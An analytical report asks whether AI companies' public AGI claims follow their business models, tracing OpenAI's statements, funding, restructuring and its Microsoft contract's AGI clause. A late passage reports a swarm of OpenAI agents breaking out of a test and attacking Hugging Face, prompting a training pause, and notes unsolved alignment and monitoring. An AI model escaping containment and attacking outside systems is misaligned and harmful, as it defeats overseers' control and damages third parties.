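# Do AI Companies' Public Beliefs About AGI Follow Their Business Models?

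## How claims about future technology work, and why a company's claims might match its business

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Companies that build and sell AI disagree in public about when it will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and whether it is a sensible measure of progress. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced, "We know how to build AGI." A month later Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, pointed to economic growth instead: "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites both remarks in a chapter on how companies use the idea of AGI.

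OpenAI depended on investors, while Microsoft had been selling software to businesses at a profit for decades. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, the largest single round by any private technology start-up, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). Each man's statement suited his company's business, because the promise of an enormous advance helps a company raise $40 billion and a focus on results appeals to customers buying office software. But two statements are not enough to show that each man said what his company needed. Microsoft stood to gain if Altman was right, because it had announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. The statements are also compatible, since someone can know how to build AGI and still think growth is the proper test of it.

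Do AI companies' public beliefs about AGI follow what they sell, who they sell it to, and how much outside money they need? If so, why? The answers would not settle whether a given claim is true. A timeline is a stated date, range or probability for AGI's arrival, and a company with a great deal to gain from a short one may still be right.

### Three axes of market position

A company's market position, as used here, has three parts. One is who pays. A consumer app depends on attention, so a sense that something huge is coming does it little harm and may bring in users. An enterprise customer, such as a hospital or a bank buying software for its staff, wants a product that does a known job reliably, and a supplier who talks about imminent upheaval may put it off. But such talk can also attract customers, since a bank that expects AI to soon do most office work has a reason to sign a contract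 early.

Companies also differ in whether they sell frontier or specialised products. A frontier company spends heavily to train models at or near the highest capability available, and AGI is the natural end point of that work. A company that sells small models for particular tasks does better if its customers believe they don't need the most general system on the market.

A company that spends more than it earns has to persuade funders that future profits will justify its losses, and AGI would be a source of very large profits. A profitable company can pay for research out of sales, so it has less need to promise AGI. It also has existing products that a radical change might threaten.

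These are guesses about incentives, and a single company's incentives can conflict. A frontier company that needs capital and sells mainly to cautious businesses has reason to sound bold to attract investors and sober to reassure customers. A company's business position can also change within a year, so a statement from 2023 should be compared with its position in 2023.

### What counts as AGI

Sources disagree on what "AGI" means and where the term came from. The AI Now Institute dates it to 1997, when people used it to mark a contrast with "expert systems", programs that applied rules within one narrow field. Belsunces Gonçalves credits it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin in 2007, and says that OpenAI brought it into use among companies and investors from 2018.

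Definitions of AGI differ in kind. Some writers require a machine that learns by itself or solves problems it has not met before, and a few also require consciousness. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires outperforming people at economically valuable work. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) requires only that AI can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a test of $100 billion in profits. In 2023, some researchers argued that language models already qualified as AGI.

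Different definitions of AGI make timelines hard to compare. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 Altman spoke of "a few thousand days", but he was talking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the AI he was describing could come as early as 2026, or much later. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AI to match humans at any task in five to ten years. These four forecasts are about different things, so their dates alone don't show who was most optimistic. A company can also move its forecast for AGI closer or further away by changing the definition, even if nobody there has changed their mind about what will happen.

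*Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of two fields of nanotechnology, found that vague, open-ended promises are powerful in policy debate but can hold back their own fulfilment, because companies hesitate to invest in anything concrete when nobody has specified the eventual demand. The finding about policy debate fits AGI well, but the size of OpenAI's funding round suggests that vague promises have not deterred investment in it.

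### From promise to requirement

Scholars had been studying claims about future technology for decades before ChatGPT, in a field called the sociology of expectations. The field examines how such claims attract money, people and rules in the present, which is a separate question from whether they come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from looking *into* the future to looking *at* it, as something people use now to raise resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty.

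The central idea is that promises turn into requirements. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) traces this at three scales. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda of a single research project and protected it. In membrane technology, a community formed around something that might one day exist. In the worldwide race for high-definition television, the promise was that of technology in general.

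In AI, the mechanism might work like this. A laboratory announces that a machine able to do most office work is five years away. Investors who believe it provide money and expect progress in return, so the laboratory has to produce interim results. Its rivals can't safely ignore the announcement, because they would go out of business if it proved right. They start programmes of their own, and outsiders take those programmes as evidence that the first laboratory's claim was credible. Officials who hear similar dates from three companies begin to plan around them. By this stage, several organisations would have to justify not pursuing the machine, even though nobody has yet shown that it can be built.

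Audétat (2022) writes in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that a promise gives a field credibility for a while, but then the field has to produce something concrete. The result can fall far short of the promise as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round. (For AGI, a better chatbot could be enough.) Audétat finds that biofuels, stem cells, autonomous vehicles and many other fields went through such cycles, but he also finds exceptions. Some fields produced results that investors thought too dull to pursue, while others kept receiving money without the breakthroughs they had promised. He concludes that finance and popularity help decide which fields get another round.

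Audétat credits later scholars with two further ideas, and lists among their works *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a 2006 editorial by Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues. The first idea is that expectations are performative, meaning they change what people do. The second is that they are situated, meaning that what a person expects depends on their circumstances. If that is right, a link between belief and market position is unsurprising, because market position is one of those circumstances.

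Economic sociologists reached a similar view by studying investment. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), Jens Beckert argued that people who must decide under real uncertainty cannot calculate the outcome, so they act on "fictional expectations". These are pictures of the future, not necessarily false, that people treat for the time being as if they were real. Carrigan's *The consequences of our expectations* (2019) takes four effects of such pictures from the book, the first being that they coordinate people. Beckert and Ergen's *Transcending History's Heavy Hand* applies the approach to consumption, investment and innovation. The approach suits AGI because no investor can work out a rate of return, but a shared picture of the future lets investors, engineers and chip suppliers plan for the same thing.

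### Who sounds certain

MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that closeness to research and confidence in it are not simply related. This complicates the argument that the confidence of people inside AI companies should count for a lot because they know the technology. Brown and Michael explain MacKenzie's pattern as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the research. Uncertainty is high among the people who do the experiments, because they know how much can go wrong in a laboratory. It is lowest among people who use the knowledge but did not produce it, and high again among outsiders and competitors, who may object on moral, economic or political grounds.

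It isn't obvious where a chief executive belongs on this curve. Brown and Michael had this problem when they interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, one of the main British companies in the field had expected to run clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, the interviewees thought that optimism had been naive, but they drew different lessons from it. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would meet fewer obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a human had gone against basic biology. A biotechnology researcher thought stem cells would meet the same obstacles, and attributed the excitement partly to people trying to raise money. So far this fits MacKenzie's curve, since the person closer to the laboratory work was more doubtful.

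But scientists also made bold claims when they were raising money. Brown and Michael's explanation is that the same person can be doubtful as a researcher and certain as an entrepreneur using the research to attract investment. People move between these roles without feeling any contradiction. If this carries over to AI, we can infer little about founders' doubts in the laboratory from their confidence on stage, and it would be worth comparing what the same person tells investors with what he or she writes for other researchers. The evidence comes from a small set of interviews in one medical field, and people who build something can also grow too fond of it to doubt it.

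Brown and Michael also point out that entrepreneurs can profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the losses if the technology later fails. Little restrains exaggeration under those conditions. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied such promises since 2002, says early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows.

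That is a reason for caution about AGI, but it is easy to read too much into it. Brown and Michael point out that people tend to reason in a circle, treating high hopes as the sign of an immature technology and immaturity as the reason to expect high hopes. Judging how mature a technology is requires evidence other than the tone in which people discuss it.

### Promises too distant to check

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI attracts a special kind of hype, which he calls "deep hype". It consists of promises that AGI will transform civilisation at some undefined point, which nobody can check now, so the disappointment never quite comes. Ordinary hype is about a product and soon ends in success or disappointment. Deep hype persists because people are uncertain about what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will come and what it will be worth, and about its effects on jobs, world politics and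 human survival. On his account, warnings of extinction have the same effect as promises of abundance, since both make AGI look urgent and unavoidable and its builders look important.

Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. This is very close to the claim this report examines, but his paper is theoretical and does not test it. It lists dated statements without comparing them with the dates of funding rounds, and Legg made his forecast in 2011, years before the funding that supposedly explains such forecasts. Belsunces Gonçalves also gets the order of two events wrong, placing the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing held that May.

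More seriously, he assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. Sustained belief in it needs a special explanation if he is right, but if AGI is feasible, some of what he calls fiction is forecasting, good or bad. A reader who rejects his premise can still accept the mechanism, because a promise without a date or a definition is hard to refute, though this describes some AGI claims better than others. Amodei named 2026 as a possible date, and 2026 is nearly over. But he also said it could come much later, and without an agreed definition, people can argue about whether it has already arrived.

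### Five explanations of a match

If a company's public beliefs about AGI match its business, at least five things could explain the match. Some would leave much more reason to trust the beliefs than others.

The most cynical explanation is strategic talk, in which people say what serves the company, whether or not they believe it. Fisher and Severini recount that the investor Marc Andreessen made this charge in 2023, when he wrote that some chief executives who warn about AI stand to make more money from regulation that shuts out start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so his own statement fits the same pattern. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, offers a variant in which the people who spread hype are not lying, because they don't care whether what they say is true. He studied company websites, posts by prominent technologists and *New York Times* articles from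 November 2022 to August 2024. These sources show what people said, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those people cared if it was true.

Selection can match a company's claims to its business without anyone being insincere, because people who already hold a belief found, join or fund the companies built on it. An investor choosing among ten founders may well back the one who expects the biggest prize, and if enough investors do that, the industry fills up with sincere optimists. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy circles often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the companies pursue it "as an entirely serious goal". If she is right, strategy can't fully explain what the companies say. Temperament may also influence who joins them. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who left Google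 in 2023 over his fears about the technology, attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

With motivated belief, the order is reversed, and the job shapes the view. Someone who holds shares in a frontier company and has worked there for ten years has reasons to find the case for AGI convincing, and may never notice how those reasons influence them. The belief is sincere, which makes it hard to distinguish from selection. The difference is whether the belief or the interest came first.

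AI companies' beliefs might also match their business models because the companies know more than outsiders. They see their own unreleased models and know how the last training run went. A company with good evidence that AGI is near would sensibly raise capital and train frontier models, while one with discouraging evidence would sell something else, so the business would follow the belief. Outside experts did disagree with the optimists. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This gap could exist because insiders had better information or because the companies had hired people who were already optimistic. Fisher and Severini doubt that technical knowledge settles the dispute, since the dispute rests on assumptions about history, such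 as whether progress keeps accelerating. Their argument is stronger against a forecast for 2050 than against one for next year.

The fifth explanation, a shared institutional position, accounts for similarities between companies' claims where their business models alone would suggest differences. Rival frontier companies recruit from the same pool, seek money from the same investors and answer to the same regulators. Fisher and Severini find that experts from competing companies disagree about when and how AGI will arrive and whether it will be good, but share the assumption that it is on the horizon and urgent. That assumption also gives the companies the same reason to race, because anyone who thinks AGI will transform society will want to build it first. Bareis describes a small elite whose members keep referring to one another, but he compiled his list of members by network sampling,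 which is almost bound to find a network. If a shared institutional position explains the similarities, being a frontier company affects a company's claims much more than who buys its product.

The way to tell these apart is to look for moments when a company's business changed and its technology didn't, or the reverse.

| Explanation | The business changes, the technology does not | The technology changes, the business does not |
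|---|---|---|
| Strategic talk | Public statements soon shift to suit the new business; private ones need not | Little shifts, unless the news is useful or too public to ignore |
| Selection | The same people go on saying the same things; the message shifts as leaders, staff or investors come and go | People revise their views much as like-minded people elsewhere do |
| Motivated belief | Views drift towards the new interest over months or years, in private as well as in public | Welcome results change minds quickly; unwelcome ones do not |
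| Better information | Nothing shifts | Statements shift before outsiders can see why, and companies with similar results converge |
| Shared institutional position | One company's message hardly moves while it stays among the frontier companies | An advance at any one company moves all the rivals together |

*Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) traces hopes for biomass gasification, a way of getting energy from plant matter, from the late 1970s through two cycles of hype and disappointment and a slower, more contested period. Those hopes adapted mainly to changes in the surrounding context and less to progress in the technology. This precedent concerns a whole field, though, while the table covers single companies.

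AI companies will rarely change their business without their technology changing too, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. A company that raises several billion dollars spends much of it on computing power, and its models improve. Strategic talk and motivated belief can also leave nearly the same public record, except for how quickly the claims change. Distinguishing them requires private documents, or statements that would hurt whoever made them if they were false or insincere. Several explanations can also apply to one company at once, since it may hire believers, pay them in shares, and send the most articulate of them to talk to investors.

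## OpenAI: from research nonprofit to consumer company

OpenAI is a useful test because its business has changed several times since 2015 and Sam Altman has been its main spokesman throughout. If statements about AGI follow business models, Altman's should have changed when OpenAI found a product, took a new legal form or needed far more money.

### Warnings from before OpenAI existed

In February 2015, before he had an AI company, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. He thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, and he wanted governments to monitor the companies working on it and require safeguards.

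In *AI Generated Business*, a history of OpenAI's business model, Merchant (2024) is suspicious of the motive. He cites an email from that May in which Altman proposed to Elon Musk that they start a laboratory. Altman wrote that if nobody could stop AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened in December as a nonprofit and said it did not need to make money. Merchant argues that fear of AI helped both founders because it cast doubt on Google and attracted researchers who might have worked for Google.

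The email does show rivalry with Google, but it also suggests that Altman thought the technology was coming. Merchant accepts that many of the people involved believed in the risks. He calls this immaterial, because the risks served as marketing either way, but it matters for telling the explanations apart. Altman held the belief in public before he had a company that could profit from it, as selection predicts. (Three months is a short gap, and he may already have had a laboratory in mind in February.)

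### The Charter and the need for billions

In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that AGI would take vast computing power and therefore billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. In February 2018 they announced they were broadening their base of funders. OpenAI published its Charter that April, and Merchant identifies the document as the point where AGI became central to how OpenAI described itself.

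In its Charter, OpenAI defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, called the timeline uncertain, and said its main duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. Keeping this promise could prove very expensive for OpenAI.

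In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. Two months later Altman told an audience that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it would. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. People laughed, and Altman said he really believed it. In July OpenAI announced a $1 billion deal with Microsoft.

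Merchant finds that OpenAI used the term AGI most at crucial points in its fundraising, and the events of 2018 and 2019 fit this pattern. But he selected the announcements he cites and didn't count how often OpenAI mentioned AGI in quieter months. Because OpenAI raises money so often, most of its statements will fall near a funding round. OpenAI also wanted billions because its leaders thought AGI required them, so the belief may have led to the fundraising as much as the fundraising led to the talk. The effects of OpenAI's commercial and technical changes on what it said about AGI can't be separated here.

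Warnings didn't deter investors, either. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld a text generator called GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and Merchant says this brought the company more attention than anything since its founding. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called that worry misplaced in retrospect. He may well have been sincere in 2019, but the warning didn't hurt OpenAI, since it brought publicity a month before the company opened itself to investors.

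### A hit product

In 2019 OpenAI said that building a product to cover its costs would mean changing its focus, and that it would license its technology instead. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and it soon had a mass consumer business. In 2025, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* was about building a consumer technology company, though Altman still traced his motives to a belief about AGI that predated OpenAI.

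OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in early 2023, a few months after it released ChatGPT and just after Microsoft announced their $10 billion partnership. OpenAI wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It favoured independent audits and thought the most advanced projects might eventually have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It also argued for releasing successively more powerful models to the public, so that society could adapt gradually.

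That last argument suited a company with a popular app better than the others did. OpenAI also cited limits on its own profits as a reason to trust it. The cap on returns gave investors less to gain from a dangerous release, and the nonprofit could cancel OpenAI's obligations to them if safety required it. OpenAI's message hardly changed between 2019 and 2023, even though its business changed enormously. If Altman's statements simply followed sales, they should have become tamer after ChatGPT launched, but at first they did not.

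### AGI comes closer and matters less

OpenAI's tone on AGI changed in late 2024. In October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, with annualised revenue that Merchant puts at $3.4 billion. It was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. In December, Altman told a *New York Times* conference that AGI would probably arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", The Verge reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. He added that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would not arise at the moment AGI was reached.

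*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts this kind of remark with Altman's earlier statement that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the earlier remark described a worst case, while in December Altman was talking about the day AGI arrived. He now associated the danger with superintelligence, which would come later, and did not say that it had gone.

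A month later he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a qualification that TIME quotes but people often drop. In an interview published at about the same time and covered in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he called AGI "a very sloppy term". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that he was telling excited fans to lower their expectations, because teasers from OpenAI employees had fed rumours that the company already had AGI.

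These remarks fit together better if AGI is a low bar, because it can then be near, OpenAI can know how to build it, and life can go on much as before when it arrives. A low bar was also commercially useful. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* cites many analysts who thought Altman wanted a way out of OpenAI's exclusive partnership with Microsoft, whose terms depended partly on AGI. OpenAI was testing a new reasoning model and had no obvious technical setback to explain away. The change in December therefore fits the company's commercial position better than its research, although nobody has shown that the contract was Altman's reason.

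In the January post, Altman wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produced. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that he was roughly right about the direction but at least several months early. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, even though few workplaces were probably better placed to adopt them. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them.

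### A word for investors and a word for customers

In June 2025 Altman appeared at a conference held by Snowflake, a company that sells data software to businesses. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter". He said steady progress mattered far more than whether people declared AGI in 2026 or 2028, but he also promised the audience at least five more years of progress at the same rate. *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) reports that he wrote that same month that humanity was "close" to building superintelligence. OpenAI's business was the same on both occasions but the audience was different, which fits a company that has to please both customers and investors.

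The better-known remark came in August, when CNBC asked Altman whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, brought AGI any closer. He replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). Users disliked the new model's colder manner so much that OpenAI had to bring back its predecessor, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025). The timing could suggest that he turned against the term because the product disappointed people.

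But he had been complaining about the word since January. Fortune (2025) described a general retreat from AGI talk that August and gave as another example Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who in April had predicted AGI within three to five years. Altman's expectations hadn't shrunk, though. *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) notes that he conceded GPT-5 couldn't yet learn continuously on its own but still expected breakthroughs in mathematics and science within two years. He was also planning to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He had changed how he wanted people to judge OpenAI's products. A company that releases several products a year gains little from a word that makes everyone ask whether each one is AGI. The August remark followed both a technical disappointment and a consumer backlash, so we can't tell from it which of them influenced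 him.

### Dates, announced on the day of the conversion

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn unlimited profits but must also weigh a public purpose. The change removed the cap on returns, but a nonprofit foundation kept control and initially held 26% of the shares. Several nonprofits and some former employees had opposed the plan, some arguing that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, but Fortune (2025) reported that California's attorney general would not fight it in court. OpenAI described Microsoft's stake as roughly 27% and worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

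*Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reports that, on the same day, Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He also said that OpenAI had committed to computing capacity that would cost about $1.4 trillion. That is around 400 times its annualised revenue in 2024, although revenue had grown since then and the cost would be spread over years. Altman said he was comfortable with the sum because of what he expected from the models and from revenue.

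The targets coincide with a commercial change more exactly than any of Altman's other statements, and depend on one more openly. Anyone who doubts that the models will keep improving has little reason to pay for $1.4 trillion of computing. The targets were also better claims than the ones they replaced, because they had dates and could be proved wrong. Altman called AGI "hugely overloaded" in the same broadcast, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. He then gave the dates and added that OpenAI might totally fail. Belsunces Gonçalves's "deep hype" survives because nobody can check it, so the term poorly describes a promise that falls due in eleven months.

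OpenAI's promises about its own conduct went the other way. In April 2026 Altman published the new set of principles that contains his remark about GPT-2. The Charter has the abbreviation AGI twelve times, and this longer document has it twice. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, points out that the promise to stop competing with a safer project has gone. By then OpenAI was worth around $800 billion. The Decoder reads the principles as a justification of business decisions, and Altman does use them to defend buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is "relatively small". (The Microsoft contract's AGI clause also appears to have ended the next day, in the view of Willison (2026).)

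The cap on returns and the promise to stop competing were the parts of OpenAI's earlier statements that could have limited it most, and both disappeared as keeping them came to require greater sacrifices. The optimistic forecasts, which required none, remained. Altman did write that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but unlike the Charter, he gave no example of what would trigger one.

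### The target that came due

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

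The objection is fair, and the definition is lenient. Altman's original target had the intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips, a condition missing from the later definition. The evidence is also weaker for long tasks than for short ones. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed someone to step in at least once, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI also warned that its research would probably not speed up as much as these figures might suggest. But interns need supervision, so none of this makes the claim false. OpenAI seems to have met a modest target on time, which is some evidence that it knew more than outsiders in 2025. That evidence would be much stronger if an outside evaluator with the same data confirmed the result.

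In the announcement, OpenAI also admitted that it did not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human help. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay published at the same time by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI follow human intentions) and monitoring well enough to go on growing its models at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences, an argument Kahn calls circular. These views give OpenAI a respectable reason either to slow down or to train smarter models quickly.

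### The postponed share offering

Five days later Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said this would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so, given "everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) also reports that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development, and that he hinted at a pact among the leading companies to slow down.

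If Altman meant it, this was a costly statement. The offering could have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion. Delaying it postpones a large source of money for a company with enormous bills ahead and makes existing investors wait longer to cash in. He was also telling customers and future shareholders that the product was dangerous enough to disrupt the company's plans. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he defended OpenAI's complicated structure on the grounds that it leaves the company free to put its mission ahead of profits and investors. A stock-market listing would bring in many more shareholders who might object to that.

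OpenAI may have had reasons other than safety to delay its IPO. Ma recalls that the *New York Times* reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. A leading consideration was the share offering of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which had raised $85 billion and reached a valuation of $1.8 trillion before the share price fell sharply. Markets were still volatile in September. OpenAI may also have been able to afford the delay. Altman said that it felt no pressure, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that investors had given it more than $180 billion over the years. She takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present problems.

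The $180 billion supports both readings. It is far more than most companies raise before listing, but OpenAI had already spent some of it, and the total is only about an eighth of the $1.4 trillion. The June report is harder to dismiss. OpenAI was already inclined to wait before the summer's safety incidents, so Altman gave up less in September than he would have by cancelling a firm plan. Safety concerns may have settled the decision, or they may have given him a nobler reason for one he had already made. The two motives also overlap, because a week of public alarm about AI is a bad time to sell shares in an AI company.

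There is better evidence for Altman's support for slower development than for the delay, because OpenAI had already slowed down once. In July, a swarm of its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, models learn from trial and error. OpenAI had not recently changed its business model, so this shift coincides much more clearly with a technical event than with a commercial one. An industry pact would set OpenAI back less than pausing alone, since its rivals would lose time too.

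The pause began in August, when OpenAI found signs that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks and restricted work on it. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total use in the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. A company can therefore slow work on its most dangerous model and keep most of its computers busy, though the slowdown still disrupts its plans.

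## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract clause on AGI

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI. People can usually say what they like about AGI without losing money, but this clause made the date of its arrival, or at least of its announcement, worth billions of dollars to both companies. The companies rewrote the terms several times, so we can check whether their statements about AGI changed along with the contract.

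### Only "pre-AGI" technology

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The license excluded AGI itself, and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its board would decide when the company had built AGI. The Decoder says the clause was meant to keep a world-changing technology out of the hands of a single profit-driven company, and that people laughed at it at the time.

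OpenAI was using two descriptions of AGI that summer. The announcement described a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. The 36-page contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, set a lower bar. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which reposts an item from The Verge. A system could do most paid work without being a world expert in so many fields. OpenAI took this wording almost unchanged from its Charter, so it was probably not trying to trick Microsoft, but its board could have cut Microsoft off well before OpenAI built the system it had described in public.

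OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, since it would keep whatever it built from then on, while Microsoft stood to gain from a delay. Neither had much at stake yet, because OpenAI had no product and some of Microsoft's money would come back as payment for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quotes OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, as saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". By his account, OpenAI could refuse to license a technology to Microsoft even without AGI.

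### A definition worth $100 billion

By early 2023, Microsoft had invested or promised about $13 billion, and ChatGPT had made OpenAI's models valuable. The two companies signed a new agreement that year, and The Information reported its details in December 2024. According to a summary of that report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the agreement held that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

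The $100 billion test makes more sense as a repayment condition than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and under the new test they could expect to earn their full share before Microsoft lost access. GeekWire reports from the Musk trial that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo in January 2023 projecting a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. That is close enough to $100 billion to suggest that the test protected roughly the return Microsoft hoped for.

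OpenAI still gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft now had a much better defence against an early one because OpenAI was still years away from its first annual profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argues that the definition left OpenAI more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse. OpenAI's one opening was the phrase "the ability to generate", because a system might be capable of earning $100 billion years before it did so, and somebody would have to judge that capability from a forecast.

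Accounts of the 2023 terms also conflict. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says AGI had to meet the profit test as well as the older requirement that it outperform people at most valuable work. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, describes two separate triggers, a declaration by the board or a profit threshold. If either was enough, the board could still declare AGI whenever it saw fit. The word "only" in the summary that Willison quotes favours The Decoder's version. The Decoder also cites one source as saying that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, an early declaration would have gained OpenAI little, yet both companies treated the clause as important when they fought over it in 2025.

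### The threat to declare AGI

By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for its conversion to a for-profit company. Microsoft wanted the clause removed, but OpenAI refused. Altman suggested that AGI was near, while Nadella dismissed this as hype, according to reporting relayed by The Decoder. Futurism cites *Wall Street Journal* sources who said Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI. Windows Central reports that OpenAI executives discussed declaring it based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

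Each man reportedly held the belief that favored his side under the contract, but these reports rest largely on unnamed sources and appeared during a negotiation, when both sides had reasons to leak. Threatening to declare AGI was also probably more useful to OpenAI than declaring it, which would have used up its best bargaining chip and invited a lawsuit from a company whose computers it relied on. We would therefore expect a good negotiator to talk of an imminent declaration, however far away he thought AGI was. Altman also played down the term in public that August, which would be odd if OpenAI was about to base a legal claim on it.

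### The expert panel

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum on 11 September 2025. Microsoft (2025) said only that they were still working on the final terms. The full agreement followed on 28 October. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI, and could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

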